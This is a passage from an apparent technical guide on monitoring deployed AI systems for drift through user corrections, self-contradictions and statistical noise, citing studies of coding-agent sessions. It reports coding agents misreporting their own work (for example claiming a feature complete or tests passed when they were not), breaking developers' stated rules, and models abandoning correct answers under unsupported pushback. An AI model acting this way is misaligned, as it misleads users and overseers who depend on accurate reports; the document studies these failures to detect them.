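Neither comparison is good evidence of drift, because the sample changed between releases. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, and the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, which brought in new developers and new kinds of work. Pushback varies widely with the kind of work, and was 74% for tasks on the visual interface of websites and apps. Claude Code's share of sessions also fell from 85% to 68.8%, but that can't have changed the pushback rate directly, because the rate covers only Claude Code.

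The way developers use agents also changed. Between February and the most recent months, "vibe coding", in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code, grew from under 20% of sessions to over 50%. Developers keep 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, against 55.9% when they share the writing, so this shift alone would have raised the overall figure. But at the September rates, even a complete switch from shared writing to vibe coding would add only 9 of the 15 points. The rest must come from something else, such as different agents, different projects or better models, and Baumann and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributed.

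A running total also understates changes over time. If the September release includes the April sessions, and they account for a third of all turns, pushback in the newer sessions alone must be about 48% to bring the overall rate to 45.7%. An operator should therefore compute the rate for each week separately.

### How two definitions can differ ninefold

Tang and colleagues studied similar sessions with a much narrower definition. They combined 5,785 sessions from the early months of *SWE-chat* with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories with coding agents. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. The same model then checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim, which cut the list from 29,896 episodes to 16,118. In over a third of the rejected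 claims, the model had faulted the agent for not doing something that it might have done outside the visible log. In others, the model had criticized behaviour that had not bothered the developer. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%.

The most common fault, in 38% of episodes, was breaking a rule the developer had stated. In 27% the agent misread what the developer wanted, in 23% it misreported its own work, and in 18% it wrote faulty code (an episode can have more than one label). In about 90% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort and lost trust. The overall rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of the episodes. Tang and colleagues note that the models and the ways of using them also changed over that period. An operator who logs only a total could miss such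 a change in the mix of faults.

Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per user turn in command-line sessions, about 70% of which came from *SWE-chat*, and 0.132 in code editors. *SWE-chat*'s pushback rate of 45.7% is nine times the command-line figure. Its April rate of 41% is the fairer comparison, because Tang and colleagues' data end in that month, and it is still eight times as high.

Differences in definition could easily account for a gap of this size. For example, if 46 of 100 user turns contain pushback, but in 16 of those the user only added information or changed the goal, 30 remain. If users complain about each fault three times on average, those 30 turns make 10 episodes. If a strict check then removes half for lack of evidence, 5 remain. The numbers of removed turns and repeated complaints are invented, but each step corresponds to a real difference between the two methods.

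Either definition could reveal drift, and the better choice depends on how much of the pushback counted by the broader one reflects the system's errors. Suppose an operator wants to detect a 10% relative rise in errors with 80% power, and turns are independent. The narrower definition, with a rate of 5.1%, requires about 29,000 turns in each period. The broader one, with a rate of 45.7%, requires about 1,900 if all of the pushback rises in proportion to errors. If only a third of the pushback comes from errors and the rest stays constant, the broader definition requires about 17,000.

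The two levels can't be compared with each other, and neither can the results of one method before and after a change in its instructions. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of reasons for rejecting a claim from the second pass, that pass kept 74% of episodes instead of 56%, so the count rose by about a third. They examined 30 of the additional episodes, and 27 were false. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.8 throughout raised the count for 500 sessions by 6%, from 340 to 362.

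The definition therefore has to stay frozen: the wording of the judge's instructions, the judge model, the amount of conversation it sees, and the rule for the denominator. An open model such as Qwen3.5-9B has an advantage here because the operator can keep a copy of it, whereas a provider may withdraw a hosted model. When a change is unavoidable, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same sessions for a few weeks and start a new series from the new one. The common log record then needs these additional fields:

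| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of event | Failure report |
| Output that the user objects to | Third answer in the session |
| Reason | System error, added information, changed goal or unclear request |
| Position | Fourth user turn |
| Episode | Second complaint about the same fault |
| Version of the judge's instructions | Version 3, in use since 1 May |

A correction's position in the conversation matters because complaints become more common as a conversation goes on. In the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled turn by turn, 43 of 74 second turns contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 turns from the fifth onwards, and most of the feedback was negative. These conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, so the rates are too high to represent ordinary traffic. A similar rise could easily appear elsewhere, though, because satisfied users tend to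 leave.

### Failures that draw no correction

A correction requires the user to notice a fault and then mention it. Baumann and colleagues, citing Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), write that AI models often fail silently. They add that agents rarely signal uncertainty, so users typically find errors only when they inspect the work. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete, and the agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. If the developer hadn't tried it, the log would have shown a confident answer and no complaint.

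Developers are much less likely to mention some faults than others. Tang and colleagues expect them to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule, but to fix a small coding mistake themselves without comment. If a system began making more small mistakes, the correction rate might barely change. The share of its code that developers commit would be a better measure. In *SWE-chat*, developers left 29.8% of the agents' lines out of their commits. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 such deletions and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most were real deletions rather than moved code.

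Survival can also miss problems, because developers sometimes keep code that they have not read. Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as commits that developers and agents wrote together, as measured by a scanner that searches code for known weaknesses. Yet developers kept more of the agent's lines when vibe coding, and in the earlier release they pushed back about equally often in every mode, so an operator could not have detected the vulnerabilities from either signal. As with reopened tasks, someone has to examine a random sample of the work that nobody corrected.

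### How much do corrections reveal?

Training models on users' corrections has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used the public chat collections WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for their logs, and LMSYS, whose users were mostly testing and comparing models. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about, taking each complaint into account, and trained on the rewrites. This helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but not on the longer and more complex ones in WildBench.

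They also found that prompt quality can confound the signal. In LMSYS, prompts that led to complaints were slightly worse than random ones, which suggests that some users complained about answers to questions they had asked badly. WildChat showed no such pattern. Praise was no more reliable, because some LMSYS users praised a model for breaking its own safety rules. An operator can control for part of this by having the judge rate the clarity of each request before it sees the user's reaction. If the correction rate rises among clear requests too, bad prompts are less likely to explain the increase.

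Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that corrections are more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual way of evaluating them hides their value. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. On 1,000 real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, respectively.

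They then selected the cases in which only the answer written with the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to choose between the two answers. On real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because the model that decided whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The same weakness was milder on the planted errors, where the stronger model chose the fixed answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

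Liu and colleagues' data contain a similar effect. They compared a stronger model's answers that took a user's complaint into account with answers the same model wrote from scratch. An automatic scorer preferred the answers that used the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, and 19% when it couldn't. An operator who replaced user corrections with a judge's opinion of each answer would probably lose information that only the users had.

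These experiments concern what a single correction reveals about a single answer. Nanda and colleagues give more direct evidence that a rate can respond to a change in the system. For 15 days they split Meta's live traffic in half, and in one half a second model monitored the coding agent and nudged it whenever it went astray. Engineers had to intervene fewer times per session in that half, and the difference was statistically significant. Both halves ran over the same days, so a change in users or tasks over time can't explain the difference.

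## How should a self-contradiction be defined and logged?

An operator can detect a contradiction even if the user never reacts to it, unlike a reopened task or a correction, because the logs contain both incompatible statements. If both are factual claims, at least one must be false, so the operator can tell there is an error without knowing the right answer.

The definition has to be strict, because two statements can look incompatible and still both be true. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for a judge that reads AI answers to questions about images. Under these rules, two passages contradict each other if they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions and at the same time, and cannot both be true. Claims that the system has withdrawn by the end of the answer, or offered only as alternatives, don't count. The judge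 must also identify both passages, so that a person can check its verdict quickly.

Instructions need a slightly different test, since they are not true or false. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding conflicts in organizations' policies, treats two rules as conflicting if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not conflict, because they never apply to the same person.

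### Where contradictions occur

An operator can look for contradictions in four places, each with its own denominator.

| Place | Example | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | "Six invoices are unpaid", followed by a list of seven | Answers |
| Across turns of a session | "Delivery is free", then "delivery costs €5" for the same order | Sessions, or pairs of claims |
| Across sessions | The same question gets "30 days" on Monday and "14 days" on Thursday | Pairs of answers to a repeated question |
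| Between the system's report and the log | "I ran the tests", with no test run in the log | Claims about its own actions |

Contradictions within one answer are rare in the best models. Wang and colleagues used 2,415 prompts chosen to provoke failures, and GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 0.14% of its answers with step-by-step reasoning on and 0.75% with it off. Most of the other 24 models also did worse with reasoning off, so turning it down may raise the rate of self-contradiction. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a model gives one answer and then reaches a different one in its explanation, usually without acknowledging the change.

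How a judge classifies faults can also affect the contradiction rate. If a contradiction appears in reasoning that the system should have hidden from the user, Wang and colleagues' judge labels it leaked reasoning instead. A system that began to leak more of its reasoning could therefore have a lower contradiction rate.

Contradictions across turns can be subtle. The instructions for *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations for testing judges, suggest having an assistant call something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". They ask for such shifts because a search for opposite wording would miss them.

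Nobody sees a contradiction across sessions unless they compare the answers. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had models write short encyclopedia entries, then gave each model the text before a sentence and asked it to write that sentence again. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 17.7% of sentences. It once gave a professor's birth year as 1955 and then as 1960, when the correct year was 1957. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both versions were false. Those models are now old, and some disagreement of this kind is ordinary variation between runs.

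Systems also misreport their own work, as the coding agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions did. The operator can check each report against the record of tool calls. Simple code can often do this, for example by looking for a test command and its result before the words "all tests pass". The check works only if the log covers every tool, because a missing record makes a true report look false.

### What does not count

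A self-contradiction is a reversal of an earlier claim that the system makes without new evidence and without announcing the change. It counts even if the later claim is right, because the user has no way to know which to believe. A system should revise its claims when it gets new evidence, so if it reports that a parcel is in Hamburg, checks the tracking page again and reports Berlin, it has not contradicted itself. An announced correction, such as "I was wrong about the deadline", doesn't count either, although the operator may want to count such corrections separately.

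Two different answers do not contradict each other if both are acceptable. An assistant that recommends one restaurant today and another tomorrow is consistent, unless it calls each the best in town. Wang and colleagues also exclude hedged statements, such as "possibly late Shang, though early Western Zhou cannot be ruled out". That is reasonable, but a system could then lower its contradiction rate by becoming vaguer. Logging the number of definite claims per answer would reveal this.

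A changed goal also explains many apparent contradictions. If a user asks for a program in Python and then switches to Java, the system should switch too. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats such changes as additions, deletions and replacements in a list of current requests. An operator's judge could use the same kind of list. Without one, it may log a correct switch as a contradiction. Systems may also often keep following requests that the user has dropped. Eight models fully solved 58 to 64% of tasks when given the final request directly, but only 18 to 26% when they had to work it out from a conversation with many revisions. Scores fell much less in equally long conversations without revisions, so length alone does not explain the drop.

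### Giving way to pressure

A system sometimes reverses itself because the user objects without offering evidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this by replying "You are wrong!" to models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, because it abandoned 93 correct answers and fixed only 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 went from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 166. Newer models may do better, but with differences this large, replacing one model with another could change this behaviour a great deal.

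*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions. After first declining to choose an answer, models accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. They apparently responded more to the fact that a suggestion was made than to whether it was correct.

These reversals need their own category because their number depends on how often users object. Suppose users challenge the system without evidence in 40 of 1,000 sessions, and it gives way in 20. If they later challenge it without evidence in 80 of 1,000 sessions and it gives way in 40, the share of sessions with a reversal doubles from 2% to 4%, even though the system still gives way to half of the challenges. The operator should therefore divide the number of reversals by the number of unsupported challenges.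 The operator usually can't tell whether the abandoned answer was right, but a judge can record whether the user gave a reason.

### From transcript to contradiction

Detecting self-contradictions begins with splitting the text into claims. In *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a model does this one answer at a time and includes what each answer takes for granted. For example, it splits "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" into one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew. After people checked and edited the claims from 227 answers, there were 888, about four per answer.

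Each claim then has to make sense on its own, so the model uses the earlier conversation to replace "it" and "that plan" with names. Without that history, the accuracy of Lewis and colleagues' method in finding unsupported answers fell from 81.7% to 77.2%. The model also has to convert relative dates to calendar dates, which requires the time of each message. "Your refund arrives tomorrow" means Tuesday if the system writes it on Monday and Wednesday if it writes it on Tuesday, so two identical messages can contradict each other.

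Next, the operator chooses which claims to compare. In a short session the operator can compare them all, but the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable in a larger collection. One of the sets of policies that Sami and colleagues used has 1,755 clauses, which make over 1.5 million pairs. They had a model add a sentence of context to each clause, then used text similarity to pick the 25 closest matches for each, which left about 31,000 pairs. A cheap model then cut these to 490, which included 92 of the 100 contradictions they had planted in the documents.

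Similarity search can miss a contradiction that is worded differently. Sami and colleagues therefore had a model write a hypothetical clause contradicting each real one, and also searched for clauses similar to it. This raised the share of planted contradictions that appeared among the 20 closest matches from 81% to 88%. An operator using this method has to keep the search model and the number of matches fixed, along with the judge.

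Finally, a classifier decides whether each pair conflicts. It can be a judge or an entailment model, which is a smaller model trained to decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. Entailment models need less compute, and the older work relied on them. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a collection of contradictory dialogues, and used it to train a model that compares a speaker's latest message with each of that speaker's earlier ones. The model was right 84.7% of the time on chatbot conversations, half of which ended in a contradiction. When Nie and colleagues ran it on every chatbot message instead, about three quarters of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

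The following results show that judges now do much better. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the method flags. The last row comes from *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which checks new documents for conflicts with those already in a collection.

| Method | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' trained model | Chatbot messages, 4.3% contradictory | 24% | 74% |
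| GPT-5 as judge, in Lewis and colleagues | Dialogues, half contradictory | 92% | 87% |
| Entailment model, in Sami and colleagues | Policies with planted contradictions | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge, in Sami and colleagues | The same policies | 94% | 76% |
| Judge in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Pairs of document passages | 95% | 79% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because precision depends on how common contradictions are, and they are much rarer in most logs than in these tests. Judges also do worse on some material. The judges that Wang and colleagues tested had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 56 to 63% on contradictions within one answer, compared with 90 to 95% on leaked reasoning. The test set deliberately included many disputed cases.

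Context makes a large difference to how well models detect contradictions. GPT-5.1 raised 29 false alarms when given only the two clauses and 5 when also given the surrounding text, although it then missed 5 more real contradictions. In Lewis and colleagues' test, GPT-5 detected 15% of contradictions when it checked each claim against a list of earlier claims, and 86% when it also had the dialogue. For example, "my brother lives out of town" and "my brother lives in the city" may be about two different brothers, and only the conversation can show whether they are.

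GPT-5 did slightly better still when it judged the dialogue without splitting it into claims. For short sessions, an operator with a strong judge could probably skip the splitting. This may not work for long texts, because when Sami and colleagues asked two other models to list every contradiction in a whole document, less than 14% of the listed contradictions were real.

Using a cheap entailment model to filter pairs before a judge reviews them risks discarding many real contradictions. In a pilot for *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, a panel of judges confirmed 126 contradictory pairs. The entailment model had scored 112 of them below its threshold, so using it as a first filter would have lost 89%.

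A person therefore has to audit a sample. In the same pilot, the judges rejected 57 of 71 flagged pairs, and for nine companies they rejected every pair that a human reviewer had considered genuine. The judge in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* typically missed passages that were identical except for one name or number, because it identified the difference but classed it as immaterial. For a support assistant, that number might be a refund amount. Simple code that compares the figures and dates in otherwise similar claims could catch some of these cases.

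The audit should include pairs that the pipeline dropped as well as those it flagged. A random sample won't contain many contradictions. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers from real conversations by hand and found only nine that conflicted with their context. At that rate, a random sample of 200 would contain about two. It is more efficient to sample heavily from pairs close to the threshold and weight the results to correct for this.

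### Pairs, sessions and repeated questions

A session with $n$ claims contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If each pair has the same chance $q$ of being a contradiction, the expected number of contradictions is

$$E = q\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten claims make 45 pairs, and forty make 780. If the chance that any pair conflicts stays the same, a conversation four times as long is therefore expected to contain about 17 times as many contradictions. At four claims per answer, a conversation reaches forty claims in about ten answers.

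Suppose $q$ is 0.1% and pairs are independent. The chance of at least one contradiction is $1 - 0.999^{45} = 4.4\%$ in the short session and $1 - 0.999^{780} = 54\%$ in the long one. If long sessions grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, and the rest are short, the share of sessions with a contradiction rises from 9.4% to 14.4%. This increase comes entirely from the change in the mix of sessions, because the rate per pair is still 0.1%.

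Dividing by the number of pairs also has a weakness, because most pairs of claims are unrelated. If a system added ten claims to each ten-claim session without adding any contradictions, the number of pairs would rise from 45 to 190 and the rate per pair would fall by about three quarters. Counting only pairs about the same subject reduces this problem. The rate per session is easier to understand and better reflects what users experience, but the operator should compare it only between sessions of similar length.

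The most popular repeated questions can easily dominate a comparison of answers. A question users ask 100 times in a week yields 4,950 pairs of answers, while one they ask twice yields a single pair. Drawing one random pair per question gives each question the same weight. The questions must also match in substance, including the customer's country or account type if the answer depends on it.

The common log record needs these additional fields:

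| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Both passages, with their times | Turn 2, "free"; turn 9, "€5" |
| Place | Across turns |
| What happened in between | New evidence, changed goal, unsupported challenge or nothing |
| Definite claims in the session | 23 |
| Pairs compared | 41 |
| Versions of the claim splitter, search and judge | 2, 1 and 4 |

### Drift without contradiction

A system can break its commitments while its stated position stays logically consistent. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, built DRIFT-Bench, whose 816 test problems involve a schedule, a seating plan or a logic puzzle. The user adds constraints over four to ten turns, and the software keeps a ledger of them. At each turn a solver checks whether the ledger can be satisfied at all, and whether the system's latest answer satisfies it. Kawada calls an impossible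 ledger a contradiction, and an answer that breaks a possible one "satisfiable drift". (This is a fault within one conversation, not a change over time.)

Kawada tested four open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters and gave them up to two chances to repair each faulty answer. Between 98.1% and 100% of the remaining errors were answers that broke a consistent ledger, and at most 1.9% were contradictions. Accuracy also fell as constraints accumulated, from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth for the largest model, which is another reason to compare sessions of similar length.

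The design partly explains why there were almost no contradictions. Every problem has a solution, so the ledger could become impossible to satisfy only if the software recorded a constraint wrongly or the model added one of its own. The repair step also gave the model the exact constraints that clashed in an impossible ledger, but only general feedback about broken commitments. Kawada expects the same pattern in ordinary conversation but did not test it.

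If an assistant confirms that "Bob is not on Tuesday" and later produces a timetable with Bob on Tuesday, a method that compares only the assistant's sentences will miss the contradiction. The operator can catch this contradiction across turns by listing every constraint the assistant accepted, turning the timetable into claims, and comparing the two. Asking the assistant to repeat its constraints is not a good substitute. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models developing research ideas broke constraints they could still restate on demand.

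Other changes in behaviour don't break any commitment. For instance, the support assistant that began to promise refunds before asking for an order number may never contradict itself.

A system can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of their 800 answers. Of these, 157 conflicted with the facts, 85 with the user's request and the nine mentioned above with the context. The conversations date from 2023 and had only two exchanges each, which left little room for contradiction. Still, the figures suggest that a low contradiction rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

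Comparing answers over time can reveal some consistent errors. Suppose an assistant tells every customer before 1 June that they have 30 days to return a product, and tells every customer from then on that they have 14, while the true limit stays at 30. Within any week before or after the change, the answers agree, so the contradiction rate for that week is zero. The error appears only if the operator compares answers from before 1 June with later ones. The operator therefore has to keep a set of old answers, and someone has to look up the actual policy, because a new policy or a corrected mistake would produce the same conflict.

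## How much do the rates move when nothing has changed?

The measured rate for an unchanged system will almost never be the same two weeks in a row. The system's answers are partly random, the users and their tasks change, and the judge makes mistakes. Operators can detect drift only when it is larger than these ordinary differences.

### Repeated runs of the same request

Claire Nicholson's *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* measured how much two small models' answers vary. Nicholson sent 100 prompts 30 times each and another 25 prompts 20 times each, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero it always takes the highest-scoring one. The prompts ranged from vague requests for a summary to tasks with strict format rules. Nicholson repeated them word for word, reworded them slightly,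 or fed the previous answer back in. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs.

| Model and temperature | Exact repeats | Reworded | Previous answer fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| gpt-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The measure divides the number of distinct answers by the number of runs, so gpt-4o-mini's score of 0.24 doesn't mean that it gives a different answer about a quarter of the time, as Nicholson reads it. A perfectly repeatable model would score 1/20 or 1/30, depending on the number of runs, instead of zero. Five distinct answers in 20 runs give a score of 0.25 whether one answer came up 16 times and the others once each, or all five came up four times. Two runs picked at random would differ 37% of the time in the first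 case and 84% in the second.

The measure also treats answers as distinct when only their wording differs. "Your refund will arrive in five days" and "expect your refund within five days" count as two answers, although a user is no more likely to correct one than the other. The near-total variety in answers at a temperature of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence about how much a correction rate would move.

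In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and compared its choices instead of its wording. Two runs of the March 2023 version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than randomness alone would produce.

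Even at temperature zero, identical requests can get different answers, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a user can get varying answers even when the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, because the same request lands in a different batch each time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the rounding changes the answer only when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. When it does, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

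A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 distinct answers on standard serving software. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Few operators can do this with a model that someone else hosts. However, rounding errors that vary with batch size have no obvious tendency to produce more or fewer corrections or contradictions, so they probably add noise to the rates without consistently raising or lowering them.

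### Does randomness add to the standard error?

For rates computed from logs, the usual standard error already includes the system's randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions that happen to be in a test. The same split works for sessions. If session $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of containing a contradiction, and the average chance is $p$, then

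$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The variance of a session's outcome is the sum of the prediction variance, which is randomness within sessions, and the data variance, which comes from differences between sessions. Suppose half of the sessions are easy, with a 2% chance of the event being measured, such as a user correction, and half are hard, with an 18% chance. The average rate $p$ is 10%, and the total variance is 0.09, of which 0.0836 is prediction variance and 0.0064 is data variance. An operator who uses $p(1-p)$ gets the full 0.09, so both parts are already included.

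This also means that setting the temperature to zero may not make a rate steadier. If every session's outcome became certain and 10% of sessions still went wrong, the variance would still be 0.09, all of it data variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly because it changes the behaviour under study. In Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was similar.

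Separating the two kinds of noise is more useful when the operator can repeat requests. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If an analyst treats their scores as separate samples, the scores must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the required difference to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

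An operator could do the same for contradictions by sending stored requests to both versions of a system many times. This wouldn't work for corrections or reopened tasks, because a real user sees one answer and reacts to it once. Wang's data come only from tests with known correct answers, so the size of the gain for contradictions is uncertain.

### Events that come in clusters

The usual standard error also assumes that sessions are independent, but real sessions are correlated. Tang and colleagues found that, in successive coding sessions in the same repository, the probability of a fault that the developer objected to was 0.519 if the previous session had contained one and 0.336 if it hadn't. For a yes-or-no event with a steady overall rate, the difference between these probabilities equals the correlation between neighbouring sessions, here 0.18.

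Some faults recur much more than others. Among neighbouring sessions that both had faults, a malformed command or tool call followed an earlier one about four times as often as expected from its overall frequency. A wrong file path, for example, could cause a fault in every session until someone fixes it.

To see what clustering does to a rate, take $n$ user turns in sessions of $m$ turns each. Let each turn have variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and let any two turns in the same session have correlation $r$. The number of corrections in one session then has variance

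$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\,\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

because the session has $m$ turns and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of turns, each pair with covariance $r\sigma^2$. There are $n/m$ independent sessions. Adding up their variances and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the overall rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 20 turns per session and a correlation of 0.1, it is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$. For a 10% correction rate over 20,000 turns, the standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.36 percentage points, as if the operator had only 6,900 independent turns. The minimum detectable change between two such periods rises from 0.8 to 1.4 points.

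Uneven session lengths make this worse because long sessions contribute more of the turns. If half of the sessions have 5 turns and half have 35, the average is still 20, but seven of every eight turns come from the 35-turn sessions. The operator should then replace $m$ with the sum of the squared session lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which is 31 here and gives a design effect of 4.0. Real sessions can be even more uneven. In Tang and colleagues' data, command-line sessions had a median of five user turns, while the longest 5% had about 59 or more.

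In practice the operator doesn't need to estimate $r$ or assume equal sessions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a rate it comes down to two numbers per user, the count of events $e_c$ and the count of opportunities $m_c$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (e_c - \hat p\, m_c)^2}$$

If the overall correction rate is 10%, a user with 20 turns would be expected to make about two corrections. A user who made six adds $(6-2)^2 = 16$ to the sum. Grouping turns by user accounts for all correlation within a user, including between sessions. When many users work for the same company and share a setup, clustering by company is safer. The formula needs a fair number of clusters, though, and an operator with three large customers has only three independent observations, however many turns those customers generate.

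Miller applied the method to test results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, for a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. The adjustment can therefore be negligible or enormous, and an operator has to compute it from the logs in question. (*evalci* (2026) is a software library that implements Miller's methods, although it expects tables of test results, so usage logs would need converting first.)

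Events can also cluster because they share a cause. If a help page goes offline for a day, fifty unrelated customers may all reopen their tasks, and clustering by customer won't capture that. Incidents like this are a good reason to examine the individual cases behind a sudden jump before calling it drift.

### Rare events need volume

To detect a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ with 80% power, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator needs roughly this many independent sessions in each period:

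$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

For a contradiction rate that doubles from 0.5% to 1.0% of sessions, $n$ is about 4,700. If the rate rises only to 0.6%, $n$ is about 86,000, because the change is a fifth as large and the formula divides by the square of the change.

At a rate of 0.5%, detecting a doubling takes about 4,700 sessions in the baseline period, which contain about 24 contradictions, and detecting a rise of a fifth takes about 86,000, which contain about 430. The number of contradictions needed stays nearly the same at any low rate, so an operator can use 24 and 430 as a rule of thumb. A team that sees five contradictions a week would need more than a month of data on each side of a change to detect a doubling. To detect a rise of a fifth, it would need about a year and a half on each side, and the system would very likely have changed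 again by then.

Small counts can also produce large percentage changes by chance. If a system produces an average of 25 contradictions a week, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 5. A rise from 20 one week to 30 the next is a 50% increase, but the difference is only 1.4 standard errors.

A count of zero is also weak evidence. If the true rate were 0.5%, an operator would find no contradictions in about 5% of samples of 600 sessions. More generally, zero events in $n$ independent sessions rules out only rates above about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If sessions are clustered, all of these numbers are higher, because the design effect multiplies the required sample size.

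### How the judge's mistakes swamp a rare event

Most of a judge's flags can be false even when its error rate is low. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a contradiction, and the judge flags 80% of those sessions (a sensitivity of 0.80) and correctly passes 98% of the rest (a specificity of 0.98). In 10,000 sessions, it flags 80 of the 100 that contain a contradiction and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. The measured rate is 2.8%, and 71% of the flags are false.

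| | True rate | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 0.98 | 2.8% |
| Contradictions double | 2% | 0.98 | 3.6% |
| Only the judge changes | 1% | 0.97 | 3.8% |

A one-point fall in specificity raises the measured rate more than a doubling of real contradictions does. An update to the judge model could easily cause a fall of that size, and so could a new writing style that the judge classifies less accurately.

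False flags add noise even when the judge is perfectly stable. Detecting a doubling from 0.5% to 1.0% takes about 26,000 sessions per period with this judge, compared with about 4,700 with an error-free one. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 610,000, compared with about 86,000.

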